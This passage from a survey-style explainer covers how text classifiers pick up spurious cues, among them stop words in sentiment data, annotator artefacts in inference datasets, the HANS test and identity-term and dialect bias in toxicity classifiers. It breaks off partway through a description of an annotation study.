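Several of the neutral words that had carried weight in Kaushik's classifiers, including "my", "it", "both" and "your", are stop words, which are very common words that text-processing programs often discard because they add little meaning. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the stop words, shuffled them and trained BERT on the result.

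This classifier was right for 68.7% of IMDb reviews and 77.3% of Yelp reviews. Guessing would get 50%, and BERT with the full text got 94.2% and 97.6%. The classifier scored between 58% and 61% on two other collections of film reviews and one of tweets. Much of this accuracy was possible without a neural network. Liusie and colleagues also scored each text by adding up log(P(w)/Q(w)) over its stop words w, where P(w) is the word's share of all stop words in positive training texts and Q(w) is its share in negative ones. They counted a text as positive if its score was above zero. This rule was right for 64.3% of IMDb reviews and 70.4% of Yelp reviews.

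Liusie and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they hold that a shuffled list of stop words should have no causal connection with the label. The standard list they used includes "not", "no", "very" and "too", and a reviewer who writes "too" many times is probably complaining. The shuffled text also shows roughly how long the review was. Still, no human reader could confidently work out a verdict from such a list, so 77% accuracy is high.

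A classifier trained on full reviews may not use this information, since it has better evidence. To check, Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDb reviews and then tested it on only the shuffled stop words of new ones. BERT scored 57.7%, and a network of the same design without pretraining scored 60.0%. Both had evidently learned something about stop words, but a shuffled list is so unlike a review that the scores are weak evidence of how the classifiers treat normal text.

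A second check used complete tweets, where stop words don't follow the patterns found in IMDb reviews. The predictions of the network without pretraining still clearly followed those patterns, while BERT's followed them only mildly. BERT also scored higher on the tweets, with 71.2% compared with 59.1% for the other network. Similarly, BERT lost much less accuracy on the edited reviews than the classifiers trained only on reviews.

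### Removing a cue and keeping the verdict

A third experiment with reviews edited the words that do express the verdict but kept the verdict the same. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK, the automatic method they published in August 2026, to IMDb and to SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. A language model proposed patterns, and UNMASK kept the ten in each collection that best combined a strong link with a label, wide coverage and few exceptions.

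All twenty were groups of opinion words. In IMDb, for example, "bad", "worst" or "terrible" appeared in 49% of negative reviews, and 75% of the reviews containing one of these words were negative. Of the reviews containing "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", 82% were positive. The average odds ratio was 5.14 in IMDb and 4.94 in SST-2, compared with 3.5 for the question mark in the invented example at the start.

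Next, as in the test on sentence pairs, a language model edited out the pattern and kept the meaning. It might replace "superb" with "first-rate". A program checked that the words were gone, and a second language model checked that the label still applied. BERT counted as dependent on the pattern only if the average probability it assigned to the associated label fell by more than 3 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

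Only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns appeared in enough texts to test, and BERT depended on none of them. Removing a pattern lowered the probability by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDb, compared with about 7 to 15 points for the patterns BERT did depend on in sentence pairs. The sentiment test was less thorough because it used one training run of one model, while the sentence-pair result held in three runs.

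Ravuru and Srivastava expected to find nothing, because opinion words go with the label by expressing it. The test doesn't support their further conclusion that BERT had learned to ignore these patterns, because a classifier that added up the weights of individual opinion words would also pass if it gave "superb" and "first-rate" similar weights. BERT could also have relied on "superb" and barely changed its output when the word disappeared, because IMDb reviews are long, averaging 231 tokens, and usually contain other opinion words.

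Another of their results suggests that BERT does need what these words have in common. They took BERT's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, and erased the directions along which texts with the eight IMDb patterns differ from texts without them. Accuracy on IMDb fell from 92% to 72%. The intervention is crude and may remove more than intended, and Ravuru and Srivastava read it as destroying the representation of sentiment as a whole. If that is right, BERT relied on a representation that "superb" shares with many other expressions of praise, so a synonym could take its place with little effect.

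### Two kinds of edit

The classifiers of 2019 failed when people edited reviews, while BERT in 2026 hardly reacted to edits. These results are compatible because the edits did different things. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, distinguishes sensitivity tests from invariance tests. A sensitivity test makes a small change that reverses the correct label, so the prediction should change too. In an invariance test, the prediction should stay the same because the change is irrelevant to the label. Kaushik and colleagues and the makers of the contrast sets ran sensitivity tests, while UNMASK is an invariance test.

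A program can pass invariance tests and fail sensitivity tests, or the reverse. A program that always answers "positive" passes every invariance test and fails every sensitivity test in which the correct answer becomes "negative". A program whose only rule is that "superb" means positive would correctly change its answer if an editor replaced "superb" with "dreadful", but would wrongly change it if the editor used "first-rate" instead.

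The results for BERT are fairly close. In Kaushik's experiment, BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews labelled 88% of the edited reviews correctly, so most of its predictions followed the verdict. The classifiers that failed badly were mainly older kinds, which UNMASK did not test.

None of these studies tested whether BERT's prediction stays the same when "horror" is replaced with "comedy" in a review. The sensitivity tests left genre words in place and changed the verdict around them, and UNMASK selected only opinion words, because they are more strongly linked to the label. BERT could therefore have lost a little accuracy on edited reviews because it relies partly on genre and other neutral words, or because it failed to detect a few of the subtler edits.

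A program that recognised opinion words and their synonyms and added them up could do fairly well on both kinds of test. It would struggle with texts that mix positive and negative opinion words, like the "thwarted expectations" reviews that classifiers had trouble with in 2002. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) took six datasets and collected 836 sentences that BERT and three other classifiers all got wrong. In 185 of them the writer expressed both a positive and a negative opinion, and nearly a third of those contained a clause with "but".

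### The dispute over which correlations are spurious

Kaushik and colleagues treated "horror" as a spurious cue and "great" as a real one. Gardner and colleagues reject this distinction in *Competency Problems*, published a year after the contrast sets. They count every link between a single word and a label as spurious, so in their ideal dataset only combinations of words would predict the label.

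For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of the sentences "It is great", "It isn't great", "It is awful" and "It isn't awful". Every word then appears in as many positive sentences as negative ones, so no single word helps predict the label. The combination of "is" or "isn't" with "great" or "awful" determines the label, so a classifier can do well only if it takes account of how the words combine.

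To measure how far a real collection departs from this ideal, Gardner and colleagues use the z-statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in texts with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. With two equally common labels p₀ is 0.5. For a word seen 400 times, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. If 90% of the occurrences are in positive reviews, z = 0.4/0.025 = 16. If 60% are, z = 0.1/0.025 = 4.

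A z of 4 would be very strong evidence for a word picked in advance, but a large collection contains thousands of words, and a few will be far from 50% by chance. To correct for this, Gardner and colleagues raise the threshold to a z of about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. The word with 60% would then have to occur a little over 600 times to pass. Because z grows with the number of occurrences, a word with 60% that occurs 40,000 times has a z of 40, compared with 16 for the rarer word with 90%.

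Eisenstein's example, "the pizza was amazing", shows that such counts can't identify which words affect the verdict. In his toy grammar, "pizza" and "amazing" can have exactly the same z-statistic, although only "amazing" affects the verdict. Suppose that 90% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, because these reviewers like pizza, and that they dislike sushi just as consistently. With 400 mentions of pizza, its z is 16. If one sentence in ten contains a negation, in positive and negative reviews alike, then 90% of the occurrences of "amazing" are in positive reviews, and the rest are in sentences like "the pizza wasn't amazing". With 400 occurrences, its z is also 16.

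In a town where people prefer sushi, "pizza" could become a sign of a negative review. "Amazing" would still be a sign of a positive one unless people there used negation far more often or gave the word another meaning. Eisenstein argues more generally that frequencies change readily from one setting to another, while word meanings are fairly stable.

The example also shows that a high z can arise without any fault in data collection. For "amazing" to fall to 50%, half the sentences containing it would have to be negated or otherwise reversed, and people don't write that way. Eisenstein concludes that a word must be linked to a label to be a spurious cue, but that the link alone is not enough. Identifying a cue as spurious also requires knowledge of the task. For example, the verdict of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film, even though some actors appear in better films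 than others.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had made a similar distinction between spurious and genuine cues. For example, "Spielberg" is associated with positive reviews but does not express praise. They trained a program on words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine, then used it to sort further words, so that people did not have to list every bad cue by hand. Selecting a classifier's features in this way improved its accuracy on texts where spurious correlations are misleading.

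Eisenstein seems to be right about how to diagnose a faulty classifier. Reliance on "horror" and "Spielberg" is much more worrying than reliance on "superb" if the classifier has to work on new reviews, and a z-statistic doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of word. Gardner and colleagues are right about what a high score proves. Kaushik's SVM labeled 80% of reviews correctly by adding up single words, so a score of 80% is no evidence that a program can do more than add up words, however legitimate those words are.

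The disagreement affects how edited data should be judged. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues checked the contrast sets from the year before and found that the edited IMDb reviews had as many links between words and labels as the originals. They attribute this to every edit reversing the verdict, and recommend edits that change the label only about half the time. In a set of yes/no reading questions, where about 43% of edits changed the label, almost all the links disappeared. By their standard, the IMDb edits did nothing to remove word cues. On Eisenstein's view, it is acceptable for "great" to still predict a positive review after editing, as long as "horror" no longer predicts a negative one.

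*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious links in the data, but that too much also removes information a reader would legitimately use. People expect praise when they see "amazing" in an ordinary review, but a classifier trained on a collection in which the word carried no information would have no basis for associating it with praise.

Some words don't fit either definition well. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that a cue can be misleading on its own even when the label depends on it. For example, removing "not" from "This is not a good film" reverses the verdict, so a classifier should change its prediction, and an invariance test would be a mistake. But a classifier that treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review will get "You will not be disappointed" wrong. Making "not" uninformative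 on average would not solve this, because the classifier has to learn how the word changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

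## Inference datasets that gave away the answer through annotators' habits

The film reviewers wrote for other readers, and their tastes made "horror" a cue. In natural language inference datasets, paid workers wrote sentences to fit labels researchers specified, and the workers' habits left cues to those labels.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false (contradiction). Researchers took up the task because it seemed to require understanding. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues,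 2018) quotes a textbook author's view that solving it perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

### Sentences written to order

To build SNLI in 2015, researchers showed workers photo captions from Flickr. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced more than 550,000 sentence pairs. Two years later, MNLI used the same method with sentences from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

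In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for the strategies workers used to write sentences quickly. One premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For entailment, the worker made the premise vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For neutral, the worker added a purpose, "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker wrote that the woman was not taking money for her sticks.

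| Label | Common strategy | Words that point to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the premise more general | outdoors, animal, instrument, least |
| Neutral | Add a detail, a cause or a purpose | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Negate the premise or change the activity | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is probably on the list because so many photos show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the example about two dogs in the SNLI guidelines contains "animals", "outdoors" and an added purpose.

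To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, log[p(w, c) / (p(w)p(c))], which is zero if word w appears with label c as often as chance would predict. They first added 100 to every count, which pushes rare words down the list. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gives counts from a third of SNLI that show the effect. "Nobody" occurred 592 times and "No" 134 times, each with 93% of its occurrences in contradictions. Adding 100 for each of the three labels lowers these shares to 73% and 52%. "Sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, and its share falls only to 77%, which moves it into first place.

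Hypothesis length was also a cue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise in 8.8% of entailments and 0.2% of the other pairs.

### Labels predicted from the hypothesis alone

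A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives too little of the input to solve the task. If it still scores well, some of the answers must be predictable from that part of the input alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

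Poliak and colleagues did the same with a small neural network on ten datasets, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 86.6% | 65.4% |
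| FN+ | A program replaced a word in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network gained most, relative to always guessing the most common label, on the two datasets whose hypotheses workers had written, but a high score does not always come from writers' habits. On SPR, the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". It could do this without a premise by using the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

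In FN+, the cue was bad grammar. Replacing a word to make a hypothesis often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", which was usually labeled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked the grammar of 200 hypotheses by hand. Among the entailed hypotheses, 88% of those the network classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 68% of those it classified as not entailed. Among the hypotheses that were not entailed, the figures were 38% and 20%. Grammaticality therefore correlated with the label, and also with the network's answers among hypotheses with the same label.

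Gururangan and colleagues also tested three classifiers that are given both sentences. They split the test pairs into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

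The same numbers also show that this reliance was limited. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard part by construction, so a model that had learned only the same cues would do very badly there. A score of 72.7% means that the full classifier made considerable use of the premise, as RoBERTa did when Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises to change the label. Part of the gap may also exist because some examples outside the hard part are easy to judge from their meaning, such as a blunt contradiction that begins with "Nobody".

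*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) trained classifiers on complete MNLI pairs, then tested them with the premises deleted. BERT's accuracy fell to 35.5%, no better than always choosing the most common label, while one older network still scored 45.2%. This suggests that BERT did not rely on the hypothesis alone, although a pair with no premise is so unlike the training data that the model's answers are hard to interpret.

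Making the pairs harder does not by itself remove the cues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers wrote hypotheses to fool existing models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. RoBERTa, trained only on this dataset, scored 71.3% on the first round with the premise and hypothesis, and 51.0% with the hypothesis alone. On the second round the scores were 43.3% and 42.6%, so adding the premise hardly helped.

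### Classifiers that recognise the writer

Some habits belong to individual workers. About 380 people wrote the 400,000 MNLI hypotheses, and a few of them wrote a large share. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) added a code identifying the worker to each text given to BERT. This raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A smaller gain on CommonsenseQA, a similar set about everyday knowledge, could be due to chance.

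BERT could also often recognise the most prolific workers from the text alone. It reached an F1 score of 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA workers. For the five most prolific MNLI workers, its scores stayed below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by annotators who had written none of its training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five different groups of five minor contributors, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On MNLI, the difference ranged from a 4.6-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

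To check whether a new worker's questions were simply harder, the researchers held out one prolific worker at a time and then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points for both question sets but barely changed on MNLI. On the question sets, then, BERT had mostly lacked exposure to the worker's style.

Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the training and test sets, which is stricter than the cap on reviews per author that Pang and colleagues used in 2002. This would show when a classifier relies on individual workers' quirks, but not when it relies on the habits in the table of cue words, because a new worker asked for a false sentence is also likely to write "nobody" or "sleeping".

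### When shared words count as proof

Other cues depend on both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't find them. If many entailments consist of words from the premise, a classifier can learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261. About half of the exceptions had a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a classifier could handle them with a second crude rule about negation.

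McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs made from 30 templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses don't follow from their premises. The test covers three versions of the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, each narrower than the one before. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS after training on MNLI.

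| Rule: the hypothesis follows if it is... | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

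The same BERT classifier scored 84% on MNLI. Guessing would have scored about 50% on HANS, but BERT almost always gave the wrong answer that the rule predicts, which suggests that it was following the rule rather than guessing. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, well below the 92% human accuracy that an earlier study had found on MNLI. Unlike the models, they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

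BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Another researcher had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data, which did little to train BERT to use this information for inference. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training set, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all six parts of the test.

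BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers also tested it on sentence types that were missing from the added examples. It handled some of these well. But when passive sentences were left out, it rejected every correct inference like the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". On a separate set of short comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer comparisons it rose only from 26% to 33%.

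### An argument test and the word "not"

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced 1,970 items that each consist of a claim, a reason and two possible unstated assumptions. The task is to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". People without training in reasoning scored 79.8%, and people with such training scored 90.9%.

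Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when their best BERT run reached 77% accuracy at choosing the correct one of two assumptions for an argument. The items seem to require knowledge that BERT was unlikely to have, such as how redirecting searches bears on a monopoly. Niven and Kao found that the correct assumption contained "not" more often than the wrong one. In 64% of items, only one assumption contained "not", and choosing it was right 61% of the time.

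The word "not" explains only a little of BERT's score. With guesses for the remaining items, the rule gets 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, on the whole collection, and only about 52% on the test items. Other words, including "is", "do" and "are", were weaker cues of the same kind, and BERT evidently combined many of them. When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%.

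They account for the other six points by adding the gains in the best runs when BERT also saw the reason (four points) or the claim (two points). This calculation is shaky because including either one lowered the score in the median run.

Their stronger evidence comes from a balanced test set, in which they paired every item with a copy that negated the claim and switched the correct answer. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is now correct once and wrong once, so neither "not" nor any other word in the assumptions helps. A classifier that ignores the claim will choose the same assumption both times and get exactly half the answers right. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5% and a best score of 53.3%.

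Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That fairly describes these classifiers, which had trained on only 1,210 items, most of them answerable without the claim. Like the HANS results, their finding doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data.

### Finding the cues automatically

In all these studies, researchers had to suspect a cue before they could test it. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava left this part to a language model. For MNLI, the procedure had five steps:

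1. GPT-4o, a language model, read 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. It proposed up to five surface patterns per batch and wrote each as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. This gave 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. Removing failures and near-duplicates left 172 patterns.
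3. A statistical test kept patterns that were linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. UNMASK then kept the ten that ranked highest for strength, coverage and reliability.
4. For each pattern, the program looked at pairs that contained it but had a different label. If the classifier wrongly gave the associated label more often than it did without the pattern, the pattern went on to the last step. All ten did.
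5. GPT-4o edited the pattern out of a sample of pairs. The code confirmed that it was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label of the new pair without seeing the old one. The rule for dependence was the same as for sentiment: a statistically significant average drop of more than 3 percentage points in the probability of the associated label.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT (points) | Dependent |
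|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| Overlap above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Both |
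| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

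UNMASK found the same cues that researchers had found by hand: shared words, negation and length. The three patterns that affected only BERT all concerned contradiction, and editing them out changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points.

Removing the last pattern, which had the highest odds ratio, lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed the test. The pattern still failed because 27 usable edited pairs were too few to rule out chance (p = 0.11). With the same average drop and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the low statistical power but still think that BERT probably doesn't use the pattern, though the data seem to leave the question open.

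The edits also make it less clear what the test measures. In one pair about temples in Nepal, the hypothesis claimed that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" could be pagodas, because "no one knows" how to build in that style. GPT-4o changed it to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". This edit removed four patterns at once, so a change in BERT's answer can't be attributed to any one of them. The new hypothesis is still negative, but the code counts it as free of negation because it checks for only 21 words, which include "can't" but not "cannot". The test may therefore underestimate how much BERT relies on negation in general. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited pairs had kept their label.

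Results on HANS show how much these cues can hurt accuracy. In the UNMASK study, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. BERT's near-chance score averages over 99% on the entailed pairs and about 5% on the others. RoBERTa got 81% of the non-entailed pairs right for the broadest version of the shared-word rule, but only 30% and 41% for the two narrower versions. The most effective fix, which made training rely less on the patterns UNMASK had found, added 12.6 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. Even then, BERT correctly classified only 19% of the non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise.

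### Language models as test-takers and as writers

Large language models can do this task without being trained on MNLI and its artefacts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o, with instructions alone, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. A BERT classifier they trained on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and answered "entailment" for 95% of the HANS pairs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. HANS has been public since 2019, so language models may have seen parts of it in training.

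A second experiment shows that a higher HANS score need not reflect better understanding. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on MNLI fell to 75%. The diagrams made small differences between the sentences stand out more, so the model rejected more inferences. This improves accuracy on HANS, where many of the pairs look alike but differ in meaning, but causes errors when a hypothesis merely rephrases the premise. Accuracy on the entailed HANS pairs therefore matters too, because a model that rejected every inference would get a perfect score on the non-entailed ones. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) still treats accuracy on the non-entailed pairs as the key measure of reliance on shallow rules.

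Word overlap may still influence language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models usually did better on inference pairs containing metaphors when the two sentences shared more words, and worse on paraphrased versions with less overlap. This is only a correlation, and the paraphrases may have been harder for other reasons.

Language models also leave artefacts when they replace the workers who write the data. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the SNLI workers' instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written sentences. A Naive Bayes classifier using just ten words scored above 60% on each of the three models' datasets.

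The models' sentences had patterns similar to the workers', but more uniform. GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by putting people in a swimming pool, while Mistral put them on a bench. "Swimming" appeared in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions. The example in the instructions, whose entailed sentence begins with "There", seems to have influenced the models too. In Mistral's data, 99% of the 16,707 occurrences of "There" were in entailments. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on the human sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones.

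Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

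## Toxicity classifiers that react to identity words and dialect

A toxicity classifier scores comments for abuse, and websites use the scores to hide comments or to decide which ones a moderator reads first. The annotation artefacts in inference datasets mainly inflated benchmark scores, but when a toxicity classifier relies on a surface cue, a website may remove harmless comments by people who mention their religion or sexual orientation, or who write in a dialect.

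### Harmless sentences that name a group

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive others out of the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Vasserman lists similar errors in *Conversation—AI*, a slide presentation on the same project. On a scale from 0 to 1, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52.

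The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The last column of the table applies this calculation to other words. The results are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

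| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated toxic share among comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The individual labels may well have been right, since many people presumably used "gay" as an insult. By these estimates, about 640 training comments contained the word, and only about 270 of those were harmless. Dixon and colleagues think the network had too few harmless examples to learn the difference between an insult and a neutral mention.

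Changing one word in a sentence confirms that such classifiers react to the word itself. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. Names can have a similar effect. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports a toxicity score of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna", though the two sentences should presumably score the same.

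The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it hard to have any discussion that uses the word "gay". But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

To repair the classifier, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They assumed the passages were harmless, and in a check of 1,000, 99.5% were. Toxic comments tended to be short, so the researchers added enough passages of each length to lower the toxic share of texts containing each word to the average for that length.

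They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. For each group they measured how much its false alarm rate differed from the overall rate, and the sum of these differences fell by 29%. The sum rose by 5% in a control experiment that added the same number of random passages. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

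However, Vasserman reports mixed results on real comments. The repair reduced the bias on short comments, where it had been worst, but did not remove it. The repair may have looked better on the artificial sentences because they were short too.

### African American English and the annotators' labels

Wording can also be a cue in comments that don't mention any group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in this dialect. In a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, the estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". No single word explained the correlation, which persisted when they excluded all the tweets containing any given word.

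They then trained a classifier on this collection and compared its errors on the two dialects. A "white-aligned" tweet is one that the program labeled as typical of white users.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Called offensive, among tweets without that label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Called harmless, among tweets labelled offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |

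The classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect offensive. It misclassified only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, so at most 0.057/0.463, or about 12%, were inoffensive. Because so few were inoffensive, calling almost every tweet in the dialect offensive gave high accuracy.

The bias carried over to other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier was more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In another collection, whose writers had stated their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the writer was African American rather than white. Sap and colleagues treat these gaps as bias because they assume that tweets in the two dialects are, on average, equally offensive.

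Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. Speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites evidence that widely used language identifiers, another kind of text classifier, are more likely to classify the dialect as non-English.

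The annotators may have misjudged such tweets because they saw only the text. To test this, Sap and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the writer's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

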